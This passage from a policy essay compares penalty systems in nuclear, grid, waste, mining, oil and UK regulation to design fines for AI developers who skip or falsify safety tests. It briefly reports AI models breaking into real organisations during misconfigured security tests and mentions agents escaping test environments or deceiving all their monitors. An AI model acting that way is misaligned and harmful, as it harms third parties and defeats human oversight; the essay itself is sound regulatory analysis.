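Outside auditors will miss things that a company's own staff know about. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A large fine could make a company hesitate to disclose such an incident.

Suppose a developer discovers a similar incident that involved a violation of a safety law, and there is a 25 per cent chance of anyone else finding out. If the fine is $100 million, admitting the violation costs $100 million, while hiding it costs $25 million on average. Under California's cap of $1 million, hiding it would save at most $750,000 on average, and could be a second violation if the law required the developer to report the incident. The low cap therefore gives companies little reason to hide violations, though it also does little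 to deter them.

An equally large fine based on training cost or revenue would create the same temptation. But a risk-based fine also gives the developer a reason to investigate the incident less thoroughly and to make it sound less dangerous. The public could then get a disclosure that leaves out the most useful parts.

The usual remedy is a discount for companies that report themselves. Begley and colleagues summarise a 1994 model by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in which offenders report themselves because they would rather pay a certain, smaller penalty than risk a larger one. Let R be the payment after a voluntary report, F the full fine, p the detection probability and s the saving from the violation. A company reports if R is less than pF. Breaking the law on purpose and then reporting it loses money if R is more than s. The payment should therefore satisfy

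s < R < pF.

For Developer A, the reduced fine R has to be between $10 million and $20 million, compared with a full fine of $80 million. For Developer B, which can pay no more than $50 million, R has to be between $2 million and $12.5 million. These large discounts don't encourage violations, because a company that hides a violation will probably never pay the full fine.

R should usually be well below pF, so that companies have a reason to look for violations they don't know about. Suppose A has an 8 per cent chance of having broken the rules by accident, and an internal review that would settle the question costs $200,000. If R is $19 million, finding and reporting a violation saves A $1 million compared with leaving it undiscovered. An 8 per cent chance of saving $1 million is worth $80,000, so A doesn't pay for the review. If R is $11 million, the review is worth $720,000, so A pays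 for it.

Begley and colleagues point out that models like Kaplow and Shavell's ignore that a company may need money more at some times than at others. If Developer B is almost out of cash, it may prefer a 25 per cent chance of bankruptcy in two years to the certainty of paying $10 million today. Letting B pay in instalments would make it more willing to report.

The EPA has offered a discount like this since 1995. Its fines have two parts, one to recover what the company gained from the violation and one for the violation's gravity. Under its Audit Policy, the agency can still collect the gain, but it drops the gravity part if the company found the violation through a systematic programme of self-inspection, disclosed it within 21 days, corrected it promptly and met several other conditions. It drops 75 per cent of the gravity part if the company found the violation some other way but met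 the rest of the conditions.

An AI law that copied the full discount would charge Developer A about $10 million and Developer B about $2 million if they reported skipping a test. The legislature would probably want to add a little to each payment, because at exactly those amounts a company would break even by skipping the test on purpose. Since the payment would depend on what the company saved rather than on the risk it reported, a company that reported itself would also have no reason to understate the risk, and the state would get an honest account of the danger.

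The EPA's exceptions, however, would be a problem for AI. The policy does not cover violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, so a developer whose model had broken into other companies' systems might get no discount. It also excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, which would rule out many of the results of compulsory safety tests. An AI law could instead give the discount for any violation that the developer reported before an outsider discovered it, and leave the victims free to sue for their losses. Without a discount, the regulator might never hear about a serious accident, though some people would see the discount as letting the company off lightly.

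## How other dangerous industries set penalties

Regulators of nuclear plants, power grids, hazardous waste and mines grade fines by how dangerous a violation is, and US law sets the maximum fine for an oil spill by the number of barrels spilled. None of these systems starts from what the plant, mine or rig cost to build. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has some of the best risk estimates in any industry, but it seldom bases fines on them.

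### Severity levels at nuclear sites

The NRC puts violations into four severity levels. Level I covers violations that had, or could have had, serious consequences for safety or security, and level IV covers those with almost no such consequences. Staff consider what happened, what could credibly have happened, whether the violation hampered the agency's oversight, and whether it was wilful. These rules appear in Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, a draft the agency's chairman approved in September 2025. According to the NRC (2026), the revised policy took effect in February 2026.

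The draft gives examples of each level in 16 separate areas, such as transport and reactor operations. The NRC warned in its previous policy that a level I violation in reactor operations is not directly comparable with one in construction. An AI law could likewise treat cyberattacks and biological weapons as separate areas, so that a regulator would not have to rank one against the other.

The normal fine depends on the level and the type of site. It is 100 per cent of a base amount at level I, 80 per cent at level II and 50 per cent at level III. In the draft, this gives:

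| | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | $350,000 | $280,000 | $175,000 |
| Uranium conversion plant | $175,000 | $140,000 | $87,500 |
| Industrial processor | $87,500 | $70,000 | $43,750 |
| Test reactor | $35,000 | $28,000 | $17,500 |
| Hospital or university | $17,500 | $14,000 | $8,750 |

Wright's draft makes the gravity of the violation the main consideration and ability to pay a secondary one. A hospital pays a twentieth of what a power reactor pays because it holds less dangerous material and usually has less money. Revenue is not part of the calculation, so a company with one reactor has the same base penalty as a company with twenty. The NRC does not want a fine to put a company out of business, and it issues an order if it wants a site to stop work.

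The fine then depends heavily on how the company responded to the violation. Unless staff use their discretion, it is zero, the normal amount or double that amount. For a first level III violation that was not wilful, staff consider only whether the company corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. If it did, it pays nothing. For worse or repeated violations, staff also consider whether the company deserves credit for finding the problem. A company that gets no credit for either finding or correcting it pays double.

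The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 describes a $45,000 fine that the agency proposed for International Isotopes. The company had imported, received and transferred nuclear material without following its licence requirements, which the NRC treated as a level III problem. Fines at level III are 50 per cent of the base penalty, so the base was apparently $90,000, about the amount for an industrial processor after adjusting for inflation.

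For lost or abandoned radioactive material, the NRC sets the base fine at roughly three times the average cost of proper disposal, regardless of severity level. This ties the fine to what the company saved, as Bentham's rule would. If the fine is three times what a company saves by dumping a device, dumping loses money on average when the chance of being caught is more than one in three.

### What the NRC does with its risk numbers

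The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades most inspection findings at power reactors by colour. For equipment failures, the colour usually depends on how much the failure raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, which could lead to a meltdown.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
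| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

This measures added risk. Suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators has been broken for three months without anyone noticing. In round, invented figures, the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, each working generator has a 5 per cent chance of failing to start, and operators have a 2 per cent chance of failing to restore power before the core is damaged.

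With both generators in working order, the chance that neither starts is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, if their failures are independent. With one broken, it is 5 per cent. The increase in the chance of core damage is therefore

0.03 × (0.05 − 0.0025) × 0.02 × 0.25 year = 0.0000071,

or about 7 in a million, which makes the finding white. If the generator had been broken for a year, the increase would be about 29 in a million and the finding would be yellow.

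If core damage would cost $100 billion, the white finding represents about $710,000 of expected harm. The NRC could set a fine by dividing that amount by the chance of detection, but under its policy colour findings do not usually lead to fines. Staff do consider a fine if the violation had actual consequences.

The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* lists several findings of this kind. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, the operator failed to promptly find and fix a water leak into an emergency generator's oil system. At Waterford in Louisiana, poor maintenance instructions left a generator out of action. Both findings were white, and both operators received a notice of violation. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 23 escalated enforcement actions against operating reactors in 2025, none of which came with a proposed fine.

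The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed 14 fines in 2024, all for users of nuclear materials and none for reactor operators. The operator of the Hatch plant in Georgia, where a technician had falsified radiation surveys, received a notice and no fine.

A bad colour leads to more inspections instead. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme were in the best performance category for 2025 and stayed on the basic inspection schedule. The other five had to resolve one or two problems of low safety significance. Operators pay for the extra inspections, which expand as findings accumulate, and the NRC can eventually order a plant to shut down.

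For most operators, a shutdown is a much bigger threat than a fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026).

Errors in risk estimates also do less harm when the estimates direct inspections than when they set fines. If the NRC overestimates the risk from a broken generator, inspectors spend a few extra days at the plant and probably discover the mistake. If it based a fine on the same estimate, the operator would lose the money and have a strong reason to dispute every probability. Operators can already contest a finding's colour at a special conference before the NRC settles it. Heim and Koessler rely on the same difference when they defend compute thresholds as a first filter.

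The NRC still fines companies when harm occurs, or when they mislead it or break rules on purpose. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed a $72,000 fine for Curium, a maker of radioactive medicines, after two workers received doses above the legal limit. The largest fine it has proposed, $5.45 million in 2005, was for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining, and the operator had given the NRC inaccurate information about the lid's condition. The NRC also issued a red finding in that case, so it does use both tools when a violation is serious enough.

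According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the fines the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2025 totalled $203,400. That is about a fifth of California's maximum fine for one violation by an AI developer. But the NRC can also suspend a licence, and California's AI law doesn't require developers to have one, so the comparison doesn't show that California's cap is high enough.

Some people at the NRC want severity levels to better reflect risk. Crowell (2025) wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* that the agency and the companies it regulates both benefit when severity levels closely match the significance of the underlying problem.

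### The electricity grid's table

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, and regional bodies enforce them. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the system.

NERC rates the danger of breaking each requirement in advance. Under NERC's *Violation Risk Factors*, a requirement is "high" risk if breaking it could directly cause or contribute to instability, separation or cascading failures in the grid. Others are "medium" or "lower". When a company breaks a requirement, officials also choose one of four severity levels for how far it fell short. FERC (2008) explains that the two ratings together give a range for the base penalty. These are some of the ranges in the original table, which NERC has since updated:

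| Risk factor of the requirement | Lower severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000 to $3,000 | $5,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 to $30,000 | $10,000 to $335,000 |
| High | $4,000 to $125,000 | $20,000 to $1,000,000 |

Officials normally start at the bottom of the penalty range and then adjust, though they may start higher, according to Certrec's *NERC's Severity-Based Sanctions Guidelines*. *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022), from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body, lists cooperation among the adjustments and says staff can depart from the recommended ranges when appropriate.

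The table leaves officials a lot of discretion, since the top of the highest range is 50 times the bottom. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards by a group of utilities that news reports identified as Duke Energy. Even if all 127 had been severe breaches of high-risk requirements, penalties for one day of each at the bottom of the original range would have totaled only $2.54 million. The length of the violations and officials' view of their combined danger probably explain much of the difference.

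If an AI law used this table, Developers A and B would start in the same penalty range because they skipped the same test. Neither rating reflects that B's violation added ten times as much expected harm. Officials could fine B more within that range, but they would need some estimate of the risk to justify it.

NERC gets part of that estimate from the company. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) defines risk as likelihood multiplied by potential harm and explains that a company must assess the risk of any violation it reports. That assessment is one factor in the fine, so the company has a reason to understate the risk, as banks did with their loans. But officials know how the grid works and can check the assessment against the company's equipment and records. FERC's penalty guidelines also base the seriousness of a violation largely on harm or the risk of harm.

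### Hazardous waste and the money saved

The EPA has a similar grid for hazardous waste. Its policy of 2003 compares the potential for harm with how far the company departed from the rule. Inflation has since raised the amounts, but they were originally:

| Potential for harm | Major departure | Moderate departure | Minor departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $22,000 to $27,500 | $16,500 to $21,999 | $12,100 to $16,499 |
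| Moderate | $8,800 to $12,099 | $5,500 to $8,799 | $3,300 to $5,499 |
| Minor | $1,650 to $3,299 | $550 to $1,649 | $110 to $549 |

Potential for harm includes the chance of exposing people or the environment to the waste and the damage to the regulatory system. A company that runs a waste site without a permit can receive a high rating even if nothing leaks, because inspectors may not know the site exists. An AI law could treat failure to report a dangerous model the same way.

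The EPA then adds the money the company saved by breaking the rule, which it estimates with a computer model. It can also add a smaller amount for each further day of the violation, and adjust the total for factors such as good faith, past violations and ability to pay.

Suppose a company saves $40,000 by leaving waste in leaking drums, and the EPA finds major potential for harm and a moderate departure from the rule. The middle of the penalty range for such a violation is about $19,250, which is added to the $40,000 saved to give a fine of $59,250 for one day. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the expected fine is about $14,800, much less than the company saves. If the EPA added $1,000 a day for another 120 days, the fine would be $179,250 and the expected fine about $44,800, slightly more than the company saves.

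Officials can disagree widely about the size of a fine, as they did in the case of Harmon Electronics in Missouri. For years, employees had thrown used solvents out of the back door of a factory. The company discovered this and reported it to the state. The EPA asked for a fine of about $2.3 million, but the agency's own administrative judge imposed $586,716, about a quarter as much. In 1999 a federal appeals court found even this fine invalid, because Missouri had already settled the case without one. AI developers that face both state and federal penalties could raise similar arguments, depending on how Congress wrote the federal law.

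### Points for mines

Federal mine inspectors use a points system. It has a maximum of 208 points, divided as follows:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Size of the mine and of the company that controls it | 25 |
| Past violations, including repeats of the same kind | 45 |
| Negligence | 50 |
| Likelihood of an injury | 50 |
| Severity of the injury | 20 |
| Number of people who could be hurt | 18 |

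The last three factors measure gravity. Inspectors rate the likelihood of an accident as no likelihood (0 points), unlikely (10), reasonably likely (30), highly likely (40) or occurred (50), so they don't have to estimate a numerical probability. Negligence ranges from none to reckless disregard.

A second table converts the points into dollars. In the middle of the table, each extra point raises the fine by about 8 per cent. The fine reaches its maximum of about $90,000 at 140 points. Because the increases compound, the 25 points for company size can multiply the fine about sevenfold. Going from low negligence (10 points) to reckless disregard (50) can raise it more than twentyfold. A legislature that copied this system for AI could decide openly how much company size should matter.

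The explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010. A violation that helped cause it would score 50 points because the accident occurred, 20 because it was fatal and 18 because at least ten people were affected. Another 50 points for reckless disregard would raise the total to 138, and two more for size or past violations would bring the maximum fine.

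The regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, can go beyond the points system for the worst violations. At the time, it could impose up to $220,000 for each violation it classed as "flagrant". It fined the operator $10.8 million for 369 violations it found after the explosion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the 29 deaths alone amount to $290 million of harm, about 27 times the fines. The mine's new owner also agreed to a settlement of about $209 million, which included payments to families and spending on safety.

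### Oil spills by the barrel

Under the Clean Water Act, the maximum fine for a large oil spill depends on how many barrels reach the water. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the limit was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

A federal judge found that 4 million barrels of oil had left the well and that responders had captured 810,000 of them before they reached the sea, leaving 3.19 million. He also found that BP had been grossly negligent.

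| | BP's maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Without gross negligence (3.19 million × $1,100) | $3.5 billion |
| With gross negligence (3.19 million × $4,300) | $13.7 billion |
| Amount in the settlement | $5.5 billion |

BP agreed to pay a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act fine for the Deepwater Horizon spill, or about $1,724 per barrel of oil spilled, as part of a $20.8 billion settlement. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well but did not operate it, was liable for the same number of barrels at a lower maximum rate. The judge took into account that Anadarko was not to blame for the blowout and fined it $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. The law also requires courts to consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's efforts to limit the damage, and the effect of the fine on the company.

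Counting barrels was hard even though oil is a physical substance. The government argued that 4.19 million barrels had entered the sea, and BP argued for 2.45 million. At $4,300 a barrel, the difference was worth about $7.5 billion. But both sides were at least estimating the same quantity, and they could use pressure readings and video from the well.

The number of barrels spilled is only a rough measure of harm, because oil does more damage in a marsh full of birds than far out at sea. A company also pays nothing under the formula when a well nearly blows out. Like other fines for harm that has occurred, a per-barrel fine does little to deter a company too small to pay it.

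### The systems side by side

| System | What sets the fine | Who measures it | Role of company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear severity levels | Actual and possible consequences, interference with oversight, wilfulness | NRC staff | The base depends on the type of site |
| Nuclear colour findings | Added chance of core damage, but normally no fine | NRC staff, with evidence from the operator | None |
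| Electricity | Danger of breaking the requirement and extent of the breach | Regional officials, who also see the company's own assessment | Can affect the adjustments |
| Hazardous waste | Potential for harm, extent of the breach, money saved | EPA staff | Inability to pay can lower the fine |
| Mines | Points for gravity, negligence, history and size | Federal inspectors | Up to 25 of 208 points |
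| Oil spills | Barrels spilled and degree of fault | Government scientists and a court | The court considers the effect on the company |

Every system that normally leads to a fine, except the one for oil spills, relies on categories. An NRC official decides that a violation is level II, and a mine inspector decides that an injury is reasonably likely. Neither has to justify a probability of 3 per cent rather than 4 per cent. A similar tiered approach would suit uncertain estimates of AI risk.

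### Whether the fines changed behaviour

The best evidence comes from pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds the following year. Almost all of the effect came from other mills, which apparently concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

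That result seems to conflict with the NRC's practice of sending notices without fines, but warnings may have meant less to paper mills because they had no government inspectors on site and little risk of losing their licences. AI developers in California are in a position more like the paper mills'. There are also so few of them that one fine could get the whole industry's attention.

Bigger fines have had less dramatic effects. Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, found that violations fell after the EPA sharply raised its hazardous waste penalties in the early 1990s, but by less than the size of the increase might suggest. This fits the studies of crime that Becker cited, in which the chance of punishment usually mattered more than its severity.

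Closer scrutiny of repeat offenders seems to work well. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA inspects serious violators more often and fines them more heavily if they break the rules again. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher with the same total fines. The figure comes from an economic model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, so it is less direct evidence than a trial like the one in Gujarat.

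In mining, higher fines led to many more disputes. Congress toughened the penalties after a series of fatal accidents in 2006, and the regulator raised its fines the next year. Mine operators contested about 6 per cent of violations in 2005 and about 27 per cent in 2009. By early 2010 the commission that hears these disputes had a backlog of around 16,000 cases. A violation counted towards an operator's history only once the case was final, so contesting it could also delay higher fines for later violations.

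Publicity affected mine safety even without bigger fines. From 2010, US law required companies listed on the stock market to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Violations by AI developers might therefore be worth publishing where investors will see them.

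Oil tanker spills fell greatly after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised penalties, but the same law increased companies' liability for damage and required new tankers to have double hulls, so it is hard to tell how much the higher penalties contributed. Fines on reactor operators are too rare to support a comparable study.

### What these industries have that AI lacks

Mine inspectors know from more than a century of accidents roughly how often a missing roof support kills people. An inspector who calls an injury "reasonably likely" in a citation is applying that experience, and a judge can compare the citation with thousands of others. AI regulators have only a few incidents to learn from, most of them recent.

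Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster without a long record of past ones. The United States has had only one major core-damage accident at a commercial power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nuclear engineers can still estimate the probability of another by breaking an accident into smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as a power cut followed by the failure of a generator.

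AI researchers could try the same approach to estimate the chance that a filter fails or an agent escapes from a test environment. But the estimate for a generator works because generators change little from year to year and can't fail on purpose. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks today may stop far fewer after criminals share a new method. Several AI safeguards may also fail from one cause, such as a model that can deceive all of its monitors. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is. Nuclear engineers also have to allow for common causes, such as a flood that disables both generators, but they have had decades to study them.

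A more practical difference is that regulators inspect these industries in person. The NRC stations its own staff at every operating nuclear plant, and federal inspectors must examine each underground mine in full at least four times a year. Like better audits, these inspections allow smaller fines. If inspectors inside Developer A's offices had a 90 per cent chance of finding its skipped test, a fine of just over $11 million would be enough to outweigh A's saving.

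Inspectors could also collect evidence before a dispute began, so the state would not have to rely on tests the developer ran later. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to accept outside evaluators inside their companies. An evaluator who can stay only while the company allows it has less power than an NRC inspector, who can enter a plant without the operator's consent.

AI also has no unit for setting fines equivalent to a barrel of spilled oil. A legislature could create one for some violations. For example, it could fine a developer for each request its model answered while a filter was illegally switched off. At $1 per request, 10 million requests would bring a fine of $10 million. Requests would be easier to count than barrels of oil leaking at the sea floor, because company logs would record them. But nearly all the requests would be harmless, and one answer that helped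 somebody make a weapon could do more damage than all the others combined.

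## Rules that combine size and risk

A penalty rule can consider both a company's size and the danger of its violation, as the points system for American mines does. Two British systems give size a bigger role. Courts in England and Wales set fines for health and safety offences from tables that grade the offence by danger and the company by turnover. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, usually fines firms a percentage of revenue that rises with the seriousness of the breach.

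### Danger and turnover in one table

British health and safety fines are criminal penalties, but the main offence is exposing people to a risk, so a company can commit it without hurting anybody.

Lord Burnett (2017), in *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R*, explains how the sentencing guideline works. The court first assigns the company one of four levels of culpability. It then rates the seriousness and likelihood of the risked harm, and uses the two ratings to choose one of four harm categories. A risk of death or serious injury is category 1 if the likelihood was high and category 3 if it was low. The court can move up a category, or move up within one, if the company exposed several people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm.

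The court next uses the company's turnover to choose one of four tables, which cover turnover of up to £2 million, £2 million to £10 million, £10 million to £50 million, and £50 million or more. Each table gives a starting point and a range for every combination of culpability and harm. The court then checks the fine against the company's profits and overall means, and takes off up to a third for a guilty plea.

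The British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* lists the starting point for fines for the worst offences as £250,000 for the smallest companies and £4 million for large ones, so size can multiply it by 16. Culpability can multiply it by even more, about 29 for a large company in harm category 3, where the starting point is £35,000 at the lowest level of culpability and £1 million at the highest.

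The guideline has no table for very large companies. Burnett says judges may go above the range for them, but that fines should not rise in proportion to turnover. Tata Steel UK's turnover of about £4 billion was 80 times the £50 million threshold. The judge in its case moved up one harm category, which raised the starting point from £1.1 million to £2.4 million.

### The Croydon tram crash

In November 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, took a sharp bend too fast and overturned. Seven passengers died and 19 suffered life-changing injuries. Transport for London, the public body responsible for the track and tunnels, and Tram Operations, the company that ran the trams, both pleaded guilty to health and safety offences.

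In *R (Office of Rail and Road) -v- (1) Transport for London* (2023), Mr Justice Fraser placed both defendants at high culpability and harm category 1. He went above the range because the failures were so serious and had put so many passengers at risk.

| | Transport for London | Tram Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £9.3 billion | £10 million to £50 million |
| Starting point in the table | £2.4 million (for a large company) | £950,000 |
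| Range in the table | £1.5 million to £6 million | £600,000 to £2.5 million |
| Fine before the guilty plea | £15 million | £6 million |
| Fine after a one-third reduction | £10 million | £4 million |

Fraser attributed the difference between the two fines entirely to turnover. But Transport for London's turnover was at least 186 times that of Tram Operations, and its fine was only two and a half times as large. Before the reduction, Tram Operations' fine was at least 12 per cent of a year's turnover and Transport for London's was 0.16 per cent.

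The two defendants argued that the likelihood of harm was low, because trams had made so many journeys over so many years without such a crash. If Fraser had agreed, the offence would have started in category 3, where the starting point for a large company with high culpability is £540,000 instead of £2.4 million. He decided that the years without a crash showed only that the circumstances had not yet combined. An AI developer could make the same argument by pointing to millions of harmless conversations.

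Neither defendant had carried out a proper risk assessment of the route. A general assessment of derailments, made three months before the crash, left out the possibility of several deaths, so the risk was rated "tolerable" when it should have been "intolerable". Fraser could correct for this partly because he had heard weeks of expert evidence at the trial of the tram's driver, whom a jury acquitted. A court judging an AI developer would rarely have that much evidence.

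### Monzo's two breaches

The FCA's civil penalties follow a formula. The FCA's *DEPP 6.5A The five steps for penalties imposed on firms* (2013) sets out the steps:

1. Take away any money the firm made from the breach.
2. Add 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of its "relevant revenue", depending on how serious the breach was.
3. Raise or lower that amount for things such as cooperation or past warnings.
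4. Raise it again if it is too small to deter this firm or others.
5. Give a discount if the firm settles.

Relevant revenue is what the firm earned during the breach from the products or business areas involved. A longer breach therefore usually brings a larger fine. A company with a big phone business would not pay a percentage of its phone sales for a breach involving its AI products, though it could under the EU's turnover cap. If revenue is a poor guide to the harm, the FCA can use another measure.

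In 2025 the FCA fined the online bank Monzo for two breaches. The first was weak protection against money laundering and other financial crime. The second concerned an agreement not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved that protection. Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the agreement's terms, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. The FCA's *Monzo Bank Limited* shows the calculation:

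| | Weak protection | Forbidden accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant revenue | £107.4 million | £4.5 million |
| 15 per cent, for the second-highest level of seriousness | £16.1 million | £0.67 million |
| After a 20 per cent increase for ignoring warnings and guidance | £19.3 million | £0.81 million |
| Addition for deterrence | None | £10 million |
| Total | £19.3 million | £10.8 million |

A 30 per cent discount for settling reduced the combined £30.1 million to £21.1 million.

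Under the formula alone, Monzo would have paid about £24 for each forbidden account. The FCA considered this too little, partly because it relies on firms to monitor their own compliance with such agreements and would probably not detect a breach. Adding £10 million had the same effect as dividing the formula's £0.81 million by a detection probability of about 7.5 per cent, though the FCA gave no such estimate.

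Developer B would have a similar advantage under this formula. Suppose B earns all of its $20 million revenue from the model. At the top rate of 20 per cent, it would owe $4 million. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, its expected payment would be $1 million, half of what it saves by skipping the test. The regulator would have to add more at the fourth step to deter it.

### Two formulas for AI

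Suppose an AI law sorts violations into three tiers by how much expected harm they add. The lowest tier covers increases of up to $25 million, the middle tier covers $25 million to $100 million, and the highest covers anything above that. Developer A's violation, which adds $20 million, belongs in the lowest tier, and Developer B's, which adds $200 million, belongs in the highest.

A *multiplier rule* would take 10 per cent of training cost and multiply it by 1, 4 or 16, depending on the tier:

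fine = 0.10 × C × m

where C is the training cost and m the multiplier. A *floor rule* would charge 10 per cent of training cost or a fixed sum for the tier, whichever is greater:

fine = max(0.10 × C, T)

where T is $5 million, $20 million or $80 million. The EU's turnover fines and the floor on bank capital also take the larger of two amounts, but T rises with the risk.

The table assumes that the court imposes the full amount and that the detection probability is 25 per cent. B can pay no more than the $50 million it is worth.

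| | Multiplier rule: fine | Expected payment | Floor rule: fine | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the correct (lowest) tier | $50 million | $12.5 million | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| B, in the correct (highest) tier | $12.8 million | $3.2 million | $80 million | $12.5 million |
| B, one tier too low | $3.2 million | $0.8 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| B, two tiers too low | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $5 million | $1.25 million |

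A saves $10 million by skipping its test, so either rule deters it. B saves $2 million, and the multiplier rule deters it only if the regulator assigns it to the correct tier. The floor rule still deters B if the regulator places it one tier too low.

Neither rule deters B if the regulator's estimate is two tiers too low. That would take an underestimate of at least eightfold, which is quite possible. The low and most likely estimates in the ransomware study differed by more than that.

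The multiplier rule does badly because it multiplies B's training cost, which is small compared with the harm, so the fine is too small as well. If the law counts only half of B's compute, the fine is half as large in every tier. Errors in the tier and in the base also compound. A tier that is one too low divides the fine by 4, so if the base is also half what it should be, the fine is an eighth of what it should be.

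Even in the highest tier, the multiplier rule deters B only if

0.10 × C × 16 × 0.25 > $2 million, or equivalently C > $5 million.

If better algorithms halved the cost of training B's model each year, the cost would fall from $8 million to $5 million in about eight months. If they cut the cost sixfold each year, the same fall would take about three months. Under the floor rule, B's training cost affects the fine only if that cost is above $50 million in the lowest tier or $200 million in the middle one.

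Larger multipliers would not solve the problem. Deterring B in the middle tier would require a multiplier of more than 10, and a violation by A in that tier would then bring a fine of more than $500 million. The health and safety tables avoid such extremes because their fines rise much more slowly than turnover.

One weakness of the floor rule is that it hardly distinguishes between violations by a large developer. Developer A would owe $50 million in both the lowest and the middle tier. If A had already skipped its test and a court would impose a single fine for all its violations, a second violation that moved A into the middle tier would not increase the fine. The law could instead add the two amounts. A would then owe $55 million in the lowest tier, $70 million in the middle one and $130 million in the highest. B's fines would hardly change.

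Whether either rule deters a developer also depends on the probability of detection. If that were 10 per cent instead of 25 per cent, the multiplier rule would not deter B even in the highest tier, since B's expected payment would be $1.28 million. The floor rule would deter B in that tier, because the expected payment would be $5 million. But neither rule would deter A in the lowest tier, where it would expect to pay only $5 million.

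### Presuming the highest tier

If a developer skips a test, the best evidence of risk may not exist, so the law could presume the highest tier unless the developer proves that a lower one is correct.

Suppose that without this presumption, the regulator can prove the highest tier in a fraction v of cases like B's, and only the lowest tier in the rest. B's average payment when caught has to be more than $8 million to deter it, because B saves $2 million and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught. Under the multiplier rule, this requires

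12.8v + 0.8(1 − v) > 8, or v > 60 per cent.

Under the floor rule, where B pays $50 million in the highest tier, it requires

50v + 5(1 − v) > 8, or v > about 7 per cent.

The presumption therefore matters most for the multiplier rule. Without the presumption, the regulator would have to prove the highest tier in most cases under that rule, but in only one case out of 14 under the floor rule.

The presumption could also be very harsh. Under the multiplier rule, Developer A's fine would start at $800 million, and the company could reduce it to $50 million only by proving that its violation was not very dangerous. A company in that position might settle even if the case against it was weak. Under the floor rule, the fine would start at $80 million, so the company would have less reason to settle. A small startup with a harmless model might be unable to afford the experts it needed to prove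 its case.

The presumption would be fairer if it applied only when the developer is responsible for the missing evidence, for example because it skipped a required test, deleted the model or refused access to investigators. A developer that filed a report late but had all of its test results would not face the presumption. The law could also let a developer meet its burden by giving the preserved model to an evaluator chosen by the state. A long record of harmless use should not be enough, for the reason Fraser gave in the tram case.

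Fraser could make findings against the tram companies only if the evidence met the criminal standard of proof, which is close to the opposite of presuming the worst. Legislators have more freedom with a civil penalty. But in an American federal case, a developer could argue that the presumption takes away the jury's role in deciding whether the violation created a serious risk.

### Fining false or missing tests separately

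A separate fine for a missing test would not require evidence about risk. The 25 per cent chance of detection in the running example assumes that nobody outside the company expects to see the test results. If the law required developers to file them by a certain date, the regulator would notice nearly every missing result. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a fine of $2.3 million would deter Developer B from skipping its test and $11.2 million would deter Developer A, so a flat fine of $12 million would deter both.

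A developer might then invent a result, which is harder to detect. If a second team repeats one test in five, as in the Gujarat trial, and always notices an invented result, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The fine would then have to exceed $50 million to deter A and $10 million to deter B. If the fine were $60 million, A would expect to pay $12 million. B can pay only $50 million, so it would expect to pay $10 million.

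The penalty for a false result should therefore be several times the penalty for a missing one. If both penalties were $12 million, A would expect to pay $10.8 million for filing nothing and only $2.4 million for inventing a result, so it would invent one. California's law caps the penalty for either a false statement or a missing document at $1 million.

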